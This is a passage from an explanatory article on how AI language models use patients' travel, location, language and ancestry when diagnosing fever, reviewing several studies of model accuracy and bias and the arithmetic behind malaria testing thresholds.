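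A respiratory infection is therefore probably the right answer to the question that Nadkarni and Omar asked. Van Dessel and colleagues agree that common infections such as influenza and COVID-19 cause most fevers after travel. But a malaria risk of 7% or even 14% is much higher than the risk for a man who stayed at home, so the trip should move malaria well up a model's list, though usually not to the top.

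The answer could be different at a specialist clinic. If half of the feverish patients from Nigeria at such a clinic had malaria, this man's probability of malaria would be about 25% after accounting for his cough. Malaria might then be the most likely single diagnosis, if the other 75% were spread over many illnesses. Readers can't tell whether this applies if the vignette doesn't say where the patient sought care.

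### The diagnosis a doctor must exclude

Doctors have to test for malaria even when it is not the most likely diagnosis. Huits and colleagues advise ruling it out in every patient who develops a fever after returning from a malarial area. For patients with no obvious source of fever, they recommend getting the result within a few hours if possible. If no other diagnosis emerges in these patients, they recommend repeating the usual tests two or three times over the next day or two, because early infections can have too few parasites to detect. Patients who took preventive tablets still need the test.

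A cough isn't a reason to skip malaria testing either. Malaria can cause prominent respiratory symptoms, and Van Dessel and colleagues list a dry cough as typical.

The same guidance warns doctors against overlooking common infections while searching for exotic ones. For patients with a fever, a runny nose and aching muscles, Huits and colleagues suggest considering a test for a range of respiratory viruses. Both sides of the dispute over the Nigeria case could therefore cite official guidance.

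A simple calculation shows why an unlikely disease can still deserve a test. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has malaria, and suppose that the test finds every case. Without a test, the expected cost is *p* multiplied by the cost of missing a case. Testing is worthwhile when that exceeds the cost of the test:

**p × cost of a missed case > cost of the test**

If missing a case of malaria is 100 times as bad as doing a test, testing is justified whenever *p* is above 1/100, or 1%. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, and the comparison should include the patient's time and discomfort during testing as well as the money spent. If a missed case were 1,000 times as bad as a test, the threshold would fall to 0.1%.

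Testing 100 men with a 7% risk of malaria incurs a loss of 100 units and finds about seven cases. Testing none of them incurs a loss of about 700 units from missed malaria, so the tests are clearly worthwhile even though about 93 of the tests will be negative. If each man needed three tests, the loss from testing would rise to 300 units and the threshold for testing to 3%, still below this man's estimated risk.

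An imperfect test raises the threshold only slightly. A perfect test would be worthwhile if the chance of malaria were above 1%, and a test that found 90% of cases would be worthwhile above about 1.1%. With a perfect test, a cough would make testing unnecessary only if fewer than about 3% of all feverish travellers from the same place had malaria.

Missing a case of malaria is dangerous because the disease can quickly become fatal. Malaria caused 9 of the 11 deaths in the GeoSentinel records from Africa. In the United States, about 10% of people with diagnosed malaria become severely ill and 0.3% die. In Milan, 19 of the 72 malaria patients had already seen a doctor who did not diagnose it.

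Doctors need less suspicion of malaria to test for it than to treat it. Huits and colleagues say doctors should rarely treat for malaria before they have a test result. So the right response to the man from Nigeria is to consider a respiratory infection the most likely explanation, test him for malaria the same day, and treat him for it only if the test is positive.

Nadkarni and Omar asked only for the most probable diagnosis, so choosing the respiratory infection counted as correct even if the model would have recommended sending the man home without a test. To distinguish safe answers from dangerous ones, researchers would also need to ask which diseases the doctor must rule out.

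### ChatGPT-4o and 114 travellers in hospital

A study from Sheba Medical Center in Israel did cover tests, and it used real patients. In September 2024, Yelin, Shirin and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the records of 114 adults admitted with a fever after a trip abroad (*Performance of ChatGPT-4o in the diagnostic workup of fever*, *Journal of Travel Medicine*, 2025). Scores that old are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the pattern of mistakes is still useful because it shows both of the effects in dispute.

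The records covered 2009 to 2024. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o what doctors knew when each patient arrived, including the itinerary, activities, use of preventive tablets, symptoms, examination findings and first laboratory results. They added one year to each patient's age to make it harder for the model to recognise a case from a published report. They asked the model for the most likely diagnosis, the three most likely diagnoses, and all the tests needed to confirm or rule out relevant diseases.

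| Final diagnosis | Patients | Named as most likely | In the top three | Model recommended a test that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 48 | 43 (90%) | 47 (98%) | 48 (100%) |
| Dengue | 19 | 16 (84%) | 18 (95%) | 18 (95%) |
| All diagnoses | 114 | 78 (68%) | 89 (78%) | 94 (82%) |

No doctors took the same test, so it is unclear whether 78% is good. When Yelin and colleagues planned the study, they assumed that an expert in tropical medicine would include the right diagnosis in their top three for 75% of patients, but they didn't measure this.

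ChatGPT-4o named malaria as the most likely diagnosis for only four of the 66 patients who had other diseases. Three of the four had been to Tanzania or Ethiopia, and one had been to India. This is much better than one might expect from the Mount Sinai results, but the tasks were very different. ChatGPT-4o had laboratory results, which can be strong evidence for or against malaria, and it could suggest any disease.

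Many of the 66 had also been to places where malaria is less common. At least 15 had visited Africa, so the model wrongly put malaria first for at most about one in five of the patients who had been there and had a different illness.

The model recommended a malaria test for all 48 patients who had malaria, but anyone who followed the official guidance and tested every feverish traveller from a malarial area would also have found all 48 cases. The model's ranking of diagnoses is better evidence of skill, because it had to distinguish patients with malaria from the others to put malaria first for 43 of the 48 and for only four of the others.

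### The ordinary infections that the model missed

ChatGPT-4o did much worse with cosmopolitan infections, which occur all over the world. It identified only 5 of 21, even when the researchers counted a recommended test as a success. It missed six of the eight cases of influenza and all seven cases of cytomegalovirus or infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever), two viral illnesses that can cause a long fever.

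The model identified the disease or recommended a suitable test for 89 of the other 93 patients (96%), compared with 24% of those with cosmopolitan infections. That group had only 21 patients, so its true rate could be between about 8% and 47%, which is still far below 96%.

A travel specialist could not reasonably ignore cytomegalovirus or the Epstein-Barr virus, the usual cause of mononucleosis. Huits and colleagues list both among the common causes of unexplained fever after travel. Yelin and colleagues usually could not tell whether the patients had caught these infections before, during or after the trip. A model that suggests only infections someone might have caught abroad will miss them.

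ChatGPT-4o arguably made the right kind of mistake. It caught every case of malaria, and most of the infections it missed, such as influenza and mononucleosis, usually get better without specific treatment. By the calculation above, missing a cold does far less harm than missing malaria.

That reading is too generous in a few cases. The model also missed two of the six patients with typhoid fever and one patient whose gonorrhoea had spread through the body, and all three needed antibiotics immediately. Influenza can also be serious for people in hospital, and an undiagnosed patient can infect others. Missing mononucleosis may lead to days of unnecessary tests for rarer diseases.

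The other explanation is that mentioning the trip led the model to overlook ordinary illness. The results fit this, but the study can't confirm it because the researchers did not give the model the same 21 cases without the trip. ChatGPT-4o might have been poor at recognising cytomegalovirus in any patient. It is harder to explain why it missed influenza that way, since influenza is one of the most familiar causes of fever.

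### The cave full of bats

The clearest evidence that details misled the model comes from the case of a patient who had returned from Guatemala and mentioned walking through a cave full of bats. ChatGPT-4o named histoplasmosis, the fungal infection discussed earlier, as the most likely diagnosis. The patient had leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people usually catch from contaminated fresh water, and the model ranked it second.

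Histoplasmosis was a reasonable suggestion, because it occurs in Central America and Huits and colleagues list caves as a source of it. A doctor who tested for the model's top two suggestions would have found the right disease. The model ranked the two in the wrong order, which is much less dangerous than leaving leptospirosis out.

Yelin and colleagues saw the same pattern with other exposures. ChatGPT-4o tended to put a sexually transmitted infection first when a patient reported unprotected sex, and malaria first when a patient had not taken malaria tablets properly. It did so even when the symptoms were not typical of those diseases.

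A few weeks later, the researchers gave the model these cases again without the misleading exposures, and the wrong diagnoses disappeared from its lists. This suggests the exposures caused the mistakes. But the researchers don't say how many cases they repeated, and they don't report rerunning the original versions at the same time, so some of the change could have come from random variation or an update to ChatGPT.

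Removing exposures from the records would not solve the problem either. The researchers knew which details were misleading only because they already knew the diagnoses. Deleting every mention of a cave, lake or missed tablet would also have removed evidence from the cases where those details pointed to the right answer.

The missed tablets are a real clue, but they can receive too much weight. Taking every tablet makes malaria much less likely, but failing to do so is only weak evidence for malaria, because most travellers don't take the tablets properly. In Milan, only 65 of the 778 had taken them properly. Even if all 65 had been to Africa and none had malaria, the likelihood ratio for not taking the tablets properly would be only about 1.25 among travellers to Africa. That would raise a 17% probability to about 20%, which is rarely enough to change the most likely diagnosis.

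The hospital records may have made this problem worse. A doctor who suspects histoplasmosis is more likely to ask about caves and write down the answer. Yelin and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have recorded exposures that pointed to a diagnosis more often than others, although they tried to limit this by using only information from the patient's arrival. The mention of an exposure can then itself hint at the diagnosis, as it can in exam questions, and a model that relies on this hint will sometimes reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

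### Why the results don't apply to a walk-in clinic

Malaria was the diagnosis for 42% of the Sheba patients, but the study included only people who were ill enough to be admitted to hospital and had a laboratory-confirmed infection. Counting only admitted patients can greatly change malaria's share. In Milan, malaria accounted for 9% of all feverish travellers but 36% of those admitted.

The table below applies ChatGPT-4o's results to groups with less malaria. It assumes the model would still put malaria first for 90% of people who have it and 6% of people who don't. The walk-in clinic in the last row is invented.

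| Share of patients with malaria | Chance of malaria if the model puts it first | Chance of malaria if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (Sheba) | 91% | 7.5% |
| 9.3% (all the Milan travellers) | 60% | 1.1% |
| 2% (invented clinic) | 23% | 0.2% |

At the invented clinic, more than three-quarters of the patients whose most likely diagnosis was malaria, according to the model, would have something else. At Sheba, a patient for whom the model ranked another disease first would still have had a 7.5% chance of malaria, well above the illustrative 1% threshold for testing. A doctor at either place could make a mistake by considering only the model's first choice.

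The model's overall accuracy would also change. Cosmopolitan infections made up only 18% of the Sheba cases. If they made up 80% of cases at a clinic, and the model still identified 24% of them and 96% of the other infections, it would find the right diagnosis for about 38% of patients, compared with 82% at Sheba. In practice, the 24% and 96% rates would probably change too, since people at a clinic have milder symptoms and fewer laboratory results.

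### Other tools and newer models

Older computer tools show a similar difference between malaria and other infections. *The use of artificial intelligence in assessing fever in the returning traveller* (Gandhi, Morjaria and colleagues, 2026) found three studies of such tools. One tested GIDEON, a program that ranks diseases by fixed rules. Its top five diagnoses included the right one for 64% of patients with a confirmed or probable infection, and for more than 80% of those with malaria, dengue or a rickettsial infection.

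Another tool, MALrisk, uses six pieces of information to predict only whether a patient has malaria. In testing, it flagged every malaria patient and wrongly flagged 28% of the others. Yelin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT-4o raised fewer false alarms, but the two studies used different patients. False alarms also do little harm here. Among 100 people without malaria, MALrisk would prompt 28 unnecessary tests. If a missed case is 100 times as harmful as a test, those 28 tests do less harm than one missed case.

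Gandhi and colleagues searched in February 2025, soon after the Sheba study was finished, and found no study of a language model. No test of a newer model on returning travellers appears to have been published since.

The closest test, *IyàwóBench* (2026), covers residents rather than travellers. It evaluates six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 200 fever cases from primary health care in Nigeria. Malaria is the diagnosis in 82 cases (41%), and the rest are typhoid, pneumonia, meningitis and sepsis. The set includes no colds or influenza, so it can't show whether a newer model would still overlook ordinary viral infections.

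*IyàwóBench* also shows that a patient's location can change what to do about a disease, as well as how likely it is. In its answer key, the correct choice for uncomplicated malaria is treatment at the local clinic, the least urgent of three options. But doctors consider suspected *falciparum* malaria an emergency in a traveller who has returned to Europe or the United States.

The comparison of 21 models mentioned earlier included newer ones such as GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but were poor at listing the possible diagnoses. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026) adds that they tended to settle on a single answer too early.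 Those were general medical cases, but settling on one answer early would also be risky for a feverish traveller, whose list should usually include both a common infection and malaria.

Repeating the Sheba test with a current model would show whether this has improved. The 21 patients with cosmopolitan infections would be the most informative, especially if the model were given each case both with and without the trip. If it recognised influenza only when the trip was left out, mentioning the trip would be the cause of the mistake.

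## Location guessed from language or origin

The Sheba records included each patient's itinerary, but people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot often don't mention a place. A model may then guess one from other details, such as the language of the question, a need for an interpreter or the patient's ancestry.

A guessed location is weaker evidence than a stated one because a patient's language, for example, only correlates with where they have been. The correct starting probability is therefore an average over the speakers who were exposed and those who were not:

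**starting probability = share exposed × rate if exposed + share not exposed × rate if not exposed**

Suppose, as in the first malaria example, that an infection causes 20% of fevers in people who were recently in place A and 0.1% of fevers in everyone else.

| Share of feverish speakers who were recently in place A | Correct starting probability |
|---|---|
| 100% (the same as a stated location) | 20% |
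| 50% | about 10% |
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 0% | 0.1% |

A model that treated a patient's language as proof that the patient had been in place A would start from 20% in every row. If only 5% of that language's speakers had been there, its estimate would be about 18 times too high.

The accuracy of a location guessed from language depends on the language. Most people who write in Japanese live in Japan. Spanish is the main language of about 20 countries, and tens of millions of people speak it at home in the United States, many of them born in the country. A model that suggests an infection found in Latin America just because a patient speaks Spanish is using a regional stereotype, because it treats the language as proof of exposure.

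### The patient who needed a Spanish interpreter

The clearest published example is the interpreter case mentioned earlier, from *MedQA-MM*, a study of whether models use the image when they answer exam questions about medical images. One question lists five liver conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, correctly chose echinococcosis, a tapeworm infection that forms cysts in the liver. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the patient required a Spanish interpreter, the model's answer changed to amoebic liver abscess, which a different parasite causes. Its explanation was that a Spanish-speaking patient "most classically suggests amebic liver abscess".

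The added sentence gives no information about travel, migration, animals or contaminated water. Even if the patient grew up in Latin America, the model's reasoning would be poor. Echinococcosis is endemic in parts of South America and in Spain, mainly where people keep sheep and dogs. Its cysts can grow for years before they cause symptoms, while an amoebic abscess usually appears within months of exposure. If the patient emigrated long ago, a Latin American childhood is arguably better evidence for echinococcosis than for an amoebic abscess.

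The example shows that this mistake can happen, but not how easily. GPT-5.4-mini received only the text of the question, and the published version of that text refers to "the findings" without describing them. The model's first answer may have been little better than a guess, so a weak cue could have changed it. A model that could see the cysts might have ignored the mention of the interpreter. The researchers picked the example because an automated judge had rated the effect as strong, and they don't report how often the same sentence left the answer unchanged.

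The researchers give two similar examples with the same model. In one, the model correctly diagnosed a rare tumour from images and text about a woman with lung nodules. When the researchers added that she identified as Black, it switched to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. In the other, adding that a patient was uninsured and had little money changed the answer from sarcoidosis to tuberculosis. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans and tuberculosis is more common in poor people, so a small shift towards each would be reasonable. But the model gave the added details more weight than whatever had led it to the right answer.

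A study could compare the effect of "Spanish interpreter" with that of "interpreter" alone, which doesn't point to any particular region. If only the first changed a model's diagnosis, the language would be the cause. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses a phrase that names no language, "Requires interpreter at triage", in a test of the urgency that models assign to patients' cases.

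### Mentioning a cue and depending on it

*MedQA-MM* also reports a larger experiment in the opposite direction. It used 302 exam questions that already contained a personal or social detail that wasn't needed for the answer, such as the patient's ancestry, migration history, occupation or drug use. The researchers deleted the detail or made it more general, and seventeen model configurations answered both versions ten times. If accuracy fell after the edit, the detail had been helping the models reach the correct answer.

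On average, the edits made little difference. Accuracy changed by −0.02 percentage points for the GPT models, −1.29 for the Qwen3.5 models, +0.05 for the Qwen3-VL models and +0.26 for Google's MedGemma models. The largest drop the researchers highlight is 3.08 points, for the smallest Qwen3.5 model.

Some answers can depend on the detail even when the average is close to zero. To find them, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mark which of the models' explanations mentioned or relied on the detail. They counted a use as "bad" only if the model had also answered the original question correctly and the edited one incorrectly. The MedGemma models used the details about four times as often as the GPT models did, but 5.8% of their uses were bad, compared with 8.7% for the GPT models. So a model can often mention a patient's background without its answers depending on it.

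| Detail removed | Uses in explanations | Bad uses | Share that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, rural residence or migration | 74 | 15 | 20.3% |
| Race, ethnicity or origin | 372 | 69 | 18.5% |
| Substance use | 317 | 36 | 11.4% |
| Occupation | 38 | 3 | 7.9% |
| Income or access to care | 40 | 2 | 5.0% |

Geography had the highest share of bad uses of the nine categories in the study. But it had only 74 uses, so the true share could be from about 13% to 31% and may be no higher than the share for race and origin. The researchers looked for details about language and travel when they selected the questions, but they don't report separate results for either, so the experiment can't show how common the interpreter mistake is.

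In these bad uses, the detail led the model to the right diagnosis, but the model got credit for reading the image when it may have relied on the patient's origin. That fits the earlier suggestion that background details in exam questions usually point to the correct diagnosis. Some of the bad uses may be due to chance, because models sometimes change their answers between runs of the same question. Average accuracy barely changed for the GPT models, so the edits must have corrected nearly as many answers as they spoiled.

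Counting stereotypes in what models write doesn't prove that the diagnoses would have been different without them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an automated check raised 3,128 flags for stereotypes in models' explanations, 514 of them for associating a group with a disease. No clinician confirmed the flags.

### When an ancestry label changes the diagnosis

Two studies outside infectious disease changed only the patient's demographic label, and they reached very different results.

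*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* tested models on ambiguous psychiatric vignettes with the same symptoms but different patient ethnicities. Models diagnosed major depression in 71% of vignettes when the patient was Latino and 24.8% when the patient was White. They diagnosed anorexia in 7.4% of Latino patients, 25.4% of White patients and 46.4% of Asian patients. Real differences between these groups are far too small to justify such changes.

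*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found few significant differences in accuracy between racial groups when models worked from text. GPT-5 had none, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had three and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one, all of them small. The researchers made 108 comparisons for the three text-only models, so about five would look significant by chance alone.

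The results probably differ largely because radiology cases tend to contain specific findings, while the psychiatric vignettes were ambiguous by design. The radiology study also measured only accuracy, which would not change if a model switched from one wrong diagnosis to another. A case of fever and muscle aches is closer to the psychiatric vignettes in its ambiguity, so an ancestry label could plausibly change a model's answer there too.

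### Emergency-room advice in six languages

A model can also react to language when the prompt contains no personal label. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Qi Han Wong gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the same case in six languages. The patient is a 38-year-old who has had a headache for two weeks that painkillers don't relieve, along with blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots in front of the eyes. The model had to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong ran each version 30 times, then repeated the test with an added sentence placing the patient in the United States.

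| Language of the prompt | Emergency room, no location given | Emergency room, patient in the US |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0% | 46.7% |

Average severity scores varied little across languages, from 7.7 to 8.0. Stating a US location raised the emergency-room rate by 47 to 77 percentage points in the five languages other than English. In English prompts, the rate fell from 30% to 6.7% when Wong placed the patient in Tokyo, and to 0% when the patient was in Mumbai.

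Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's customs for seeking care. In Japan, for example, patients usually go to a clinic first. Geography never appeared in the model's explanations, so a reader would have had no sign that it was assuming a location.

The results fit this account only partly. If language mattered only as a clue to the country, stating the country should have brought the rates for the six languages closer together. Instead, the gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 30 percentage points to about 57. With the patient in the United States, the model recommended the emergency room in 29 of 30 runs in Chinese but in only 12 of 30 in English. Perhaps a Chinese prompt from someone in the United States suggests a visitor or recent arrival who has no regular doctor. Guessing the country from the language also doesn't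 explain why the Arabic result matched the English one when no location was given.

Small differences in wording between the prompts could account for some of this. Each language had one prompt, and no doctor or native speaker independently checked that the prompts were equivalent. Thirty runs show how consistently the model answers one prompt, but not how it would answer other descriptions of the same headache. A Japanese prompt with the patient in Tokyo would have been a good further test, because adding Tokyo should have changed almost nothing if the model was already answering as if the patient were in Japan.

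It is also unclear which advice was best, because no doctors answered the same questions. Headache with blurred vision and morning nausea can be a sign of raised pressure inside the skull. This needs prompt attention anywhere, but the quickest way to get a scan differs between countries.

The experiment measured one model's advice on where to seek care in one case, not its diagnoses. The model named a diagnosis each time, but Wong doesn't report whether the diagnosis varied. Wong does say the explanations described the same clinical picture in every language.

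### Comprehension, disease frequency and care norms

Language can change a model's answer in at least three ways. The model may understand or reason about the symptoms less well in some languages. It may assume that different diseases are common, or that the patient lives under different customs and guidelines for care. Any of these could lower a model's score, but only the second would be a location effect that changes diagnostic accuracy through disease base rates.

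Assumed care norms, rather than poor comprehension, most likely explain the headache results. When Wong had Gemini translate the Japanese prompt into English and then answer the translation, it recommended the emergency room in 36.7% of runs, close to the 30% for the original English prompt. Gemini could evidently translate the Japanese description of the symptoms well enough. The similar severity scores also support this explanation.

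Results from the French version of TRINDs, the tropical-disease vignettes described earlier, point more towards a comprehension problem. A researcher on Asiedu and colleagues' team translated the 52 personas into French. Gemini Ultra's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 46.0%, a loss of about eight patients, while MedLM's fell only from 47.9% to 46.0%, or about one patient. In the French text, the man with sleeping sickness still lives in Uige province, so a missing location can't explain the drop. Care norms shouldn't matter either, because the question asks only for a diagnosis.

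Yet 46.0% is almost the same as Gemini Ultra's score in English with symptoms and no context (46.8%). That could be a coincidence, or the model may have made less use of the location and risk factors when they were in French. It might also have treated a French speaker in Angola as a visitor and favoured different diseases. Testing the French personas with symptoms alone would help separate these possibilities. If accuracy were still about 15 points lower in French than in English, the model probably had trouble interpreting the symptoms themselves.

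A larger comparison also suggests that comprehension and reasoning are the main problem. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, tested five models on 180 vignettes from 16 medical specialties. Two doctors scored each answer out of 18 for the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. Four models scored higher in English, by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points. OpenAI's o3 did equally well in both languages, but its median was the full 18 points, which left little room for a difference.

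Using French affected the final diagnosis less than the reasoning. Only Llama-3.1-405B was significantly less accurate in French, with full marks for the diagnosis in 63.3% of assessments, compared with 68.1% in English. GPT-4-Turbo earned the mark for considering suitable alternative diagnoses in 65.0% of assessments in French, compared with 78.1% in English. The GPT-4-Turbo result is less reliable because the two doctors often disagreed about this mark.

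Bazoge and colleagues wrote the vignettes in French, at a hospital in Nantes. Most of the models did worse in French than in English. Assuming a patient in France should, if anything, have helped them, because French doctors had set the answers. The study also included 17 vignettes that required combining a disease's prevalence with the findings. A change in assumed disease frequency should show up most clearly there, but none of the models had a significant language gap on them. With so few vignettes, the tests could easily have missed one. The tests were also designed to detect only an advantage in English, so they could not have confirmed one in French.

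Diagnostic accuracy doesn't always differ much between languages. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested GPT-4o on 4,917 cases of genetic disease in ten languages. The model ranked the correct disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% in the other nine. The researchers built the prompts from translated lists of standard medical terms, which made them easier to understand than a patient's own account. Where a patient has recently been also matters much less for most genetic diseases than for infections. The result suggests that language has little effect on accuracy when the prompt is easy to understand and the diagnosis depends little on geography.

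### French prompts and American guidelines

A study of brain and spine imaging tested care norms more directly and found a much smaller effect of language than Wong did. In *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 vignettes on which a US guideline and a guideline from elsewhere conflicted. For example, for a suspected stroke, US protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones emphasise early MRI. The researchers asked three models which imaging to perform, without mentioning a country or a guideline.

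All three models followed the US guideline in 27 of the 30 vignettes in English. In French, OpenAI's o3 followed it in 26, DeepSeek R1 in 25, and Mistral Large, developed by a French company, in 24. So the language of the prompt changed the advice in very few cases, and the models mostly assumed American practice in both languages.

This seems to contradict Wong's result, but the two experiments used different models and different kinds of prompts. Wong's prompts came from a patient deciding where to go, while these came from a doctor ordering a scan. French was also only a partial clue to the right guideline, because some of the alternatives to US advice were British, Canadian or European. Correctly inferring that the doctor was in France would not have given a model any reason to follow a British guideline.

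The models may also have lacked the knowledge to act on a correct guess. When Bazerbachi and colleagues named the guideline to follow, the three models applied US guidelines correctly in 77% to 87% of cases but non-US guidelines in only 30% to 37%. When the researchers attached the full text of the guideline, accuracy on the non-US guidelines rose to between 80% and 90%, so the models could evidently apply them once they had the text. Even if a French prompt led the models to assume a hospital in France, they might still have recommended an American scan because they didn't know the French advice well enough.

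## Whether instructions and local data can correct the use of location

Developers can change how a model uses location without retraining it. They can withhold the location, state it in more detail or have the model ask for it. They can also instruct the model how to weigh it, supply figures on local disease, or have a separate program calculate the probabilities. People who think location misleads models will tend to withhold it or add a warning, while those who think models lack information will want to supply more.

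Withholding a location helps with some patients and harms others. The frontier models did better without the location cue on the cases that Nadkarni and Omar wrote, while Gemini Ultra did worse on TRINDs without the location and other context. A developer doesn't know in advance which kind of patient a model will see. Withholding has another drawback that neither result includes, which is that a model can't recommend a malaria test based on a trip left out of the prompt.

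Stating the location precisely avoids that loss. For a patient with a fever, a useful record would give the home town, each place visited, the dates, the activities there and any preventive tablets taken. But each added detail could distract the model, as the cave full of bats distracted ChatGPT-4o. Stating a country also doesn't make a model's behaviour uniform, as Wong's headache case showed. None of the experiments described so far compared a bare country name with a full travel record.

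### Instructing the model how to weigh a detail

Nadkarni and Omar tested two sets of instructions against their ordinary prompt, in which they asked for the single most probable diagnosis. In the first set, they told the models to prioritise base rates, common causes, the time course and the whole presentation, and not to let vivid details such as travel or occupation decide the answer "unless they materially change the probability". In the second, they told the models to act as a risk-averse clinician and give substantial weight to travel, unusual exposures and similar details when these made a rare, serious disease plausible.

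| Models and instruction | Chose the lure, no cue | Chose the lure, with cue | Correct, no cue | Correct, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, ordinary prompt | 22.6% | 50.7% | 65.2% | 44.7% |
| Frontier models, base rates | 15.9% | 25.6% | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| Frontier models, rare or serious disease | 42.2% | 73.5% | 42.7% | 23.5% |
| Core panel, ordinary prompt | 23.1% | 57.9% | 61.2% | 35.4% |
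| Core panel, base rates | 16.7% | 35.1% | 69.6% | 57.1% |
| Core panel, rare or serious disease | 48.1% | 75.1% | 35.1% | 18.9% |

The base-rate instruction halved how often the frontier models chose the lure on cases with a cue and raised their accuracy by almost 24 points. Some of that improvement was unrelated to the cue, since the models also chose the lure less often when there was none. The cue's effect, the gap between the two lure columns, fell from 28 points to 10 in the frontier models and from 35 to 18 in the core panel.

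With the instruction, the frontier models scored 68.5% on cases that included the cue, slightly above the 65.2% they scored under the ordinary prompt without it. On this set, the instruction worked at least as well as deleting the detail, and it left the trip in the record for anyone deciding on tests. Claude Opus 4.8 benefited most. Under the instruction, its accuracy was 75.0% with the cue and 74.8% without it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still lost 8.5 points with the cue.

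However, the instruction listed the kinds of detail that the researchers had planted, so it came close to identifying the misleading details for the models. The researchers had also chosen the correct answers partly by how common each disease is, so "prioritise common causes" partly describes how they chose the answers. That could explain why accuracy rose by 7.6 points even in cases without a cue. A fairer test would ask the models to estimate how common each diagnosis is among similar patients, without mentioning travel.

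"Base rates" is also ambiguous. For the man just back from Nigeria, a model could follow the instruction and still use the rate among all young men with a cough instead of the rate among feverish travellers.

Models given the instruction about rare or serious disease scored very poorly in the table, partly because of how the test was scored. The models were told to avoid missing dangerous diseases and then to choose one of four options, but not to choose the most probable one, so a model that answered "malaria" had arguably followed the instruction. The instruction also affected cases without a cue, where Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the lure 58.0% of the time. This kind of instruction is poorly suited to a tool that reports one diagnosis. It would make more sense in a tool that lists the most likely diagnosis separately from the diseases to rule out.

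The base-rate instruction changed the models' explanations as well as their answers. In samples of 500 explanations of cases with a cue, it raised the share that mentioned disease prevalence from 29% to 53% and lowered the share of confident wrong answers from 40% to 28%, which is still high for a user who relies on the stated confidence.

### How many imported infections the instruction would miss

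The lure is always wrong in this set, so ignoring the cue improves a model's score. If frontier models had taken the base-rate instruction to mean that they should ignore the cue, they would have scored 72.8% on the cases with a cue, the same as without one, instead of 68.5%. The set therefore can't show how often the instruction would make a model miss a real case of malaria.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, all have a detail such as a recent trip, 900 have a common illness and 100 have the regional disease. If the instruction reduced lure choices by 25.1 percentage points, as it did in the frontier models, it would prevent about 226 false alarms among the 900. If missing the regional disease were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, in line with the earlier illustration for malaria, the instruction could cause at most two extra misses among the 100 patients with the disease and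 still be worthwhile. If a miss were only ten times as bad, it could cause up to 22.

An easy first check would be to run the ordinary prompt and the base-rate instruction on the TRINDs personas, where the regional disease is always the marked answer. Any drop in accuracy under the instruction would roughly indicate how often it makes a model miss a regional disease. But the TRINDs patients often have distinctive symptoms, and their vignettes are written in a different style, so a model could do well on both sets by recognising which set a case came from.

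### A test set with both kinds of patient

A better test would include both kinds of patient in each family of cases. Each family would have four versions, with the same list of diagnoses to choose from and the same wording wherever possible.

| Recent trip | Findings | Most likely diagnosis | Malaria test needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Fever, cough, runny nose | Respiratory infection | Yes |
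| Nigeria | Fever, no cough, low platelets | Malaria | Yes |
| Ghana | Fever, no cough, low platelets | Malaria | Yes |
| Norway | Fever, no cough, low platelets | Another viral infection | No |

Malaria is the correct answer in half of the versions, so a model that always or never chose it would score 50%. A model that ignored the place would give the same answer in the last three rows and get at least one wrong. A model that relied only on the place would diagnose malaria in the first row. Different answers for Nigeria and Ghana would suggest that the model was reacting to the country's name. The researchers could count a family as passed only if the model got all four versions right.

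The answer key should come from real patients with confirmed diagnoses, or from a calculation that anyone can check. For example, by the rough method used earlier for the man from Nigeria, a low platelet count would put the probability of malaria at about 73%, even before allowing for the missing cough. The vignette would need to include the type of clinic and the full travel record described above. The test should leave out families in which the top two diagnoses are nearly tied, or score them by the probabilities the model gives. Doctors should also answer every version.

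The set would have to be large to detect the small losses that matter. If an instruction made a model miss an extra 3% of malaria cases, measuring that loss to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 malaria cases. A half-and-half mix is far from what most clinics see, so the researchers would have to report error rates separately for the two kinds of patient. A clinic could then apply those rates to its own mix.

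### Showing the model worked examples

Developers can also put solved cases in the prompt. Asiedu and colleagues gave Gemini Ultra the full original set of TRINDs personas with their answers, instead of two examples, and tested it on variants written by a language model. In one group of 2,635 variants, the patient's details were changed, including the location. Another 2,651 also described different common symptoms of the same disease.

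The examples raised accuracy significantly in both groups, though by less where the symptoms differed. Asiedu and colleagues conclude that a small set of good examples makes a model more robust across locations and styles of question. But the variants came from the same personas that served as examples, so the prompt contained a solved case of every disease in the test. Gemini Ultra could often have found the answer by matching a patient to the nearest example, which would explain the smaller gain on new symptoms.

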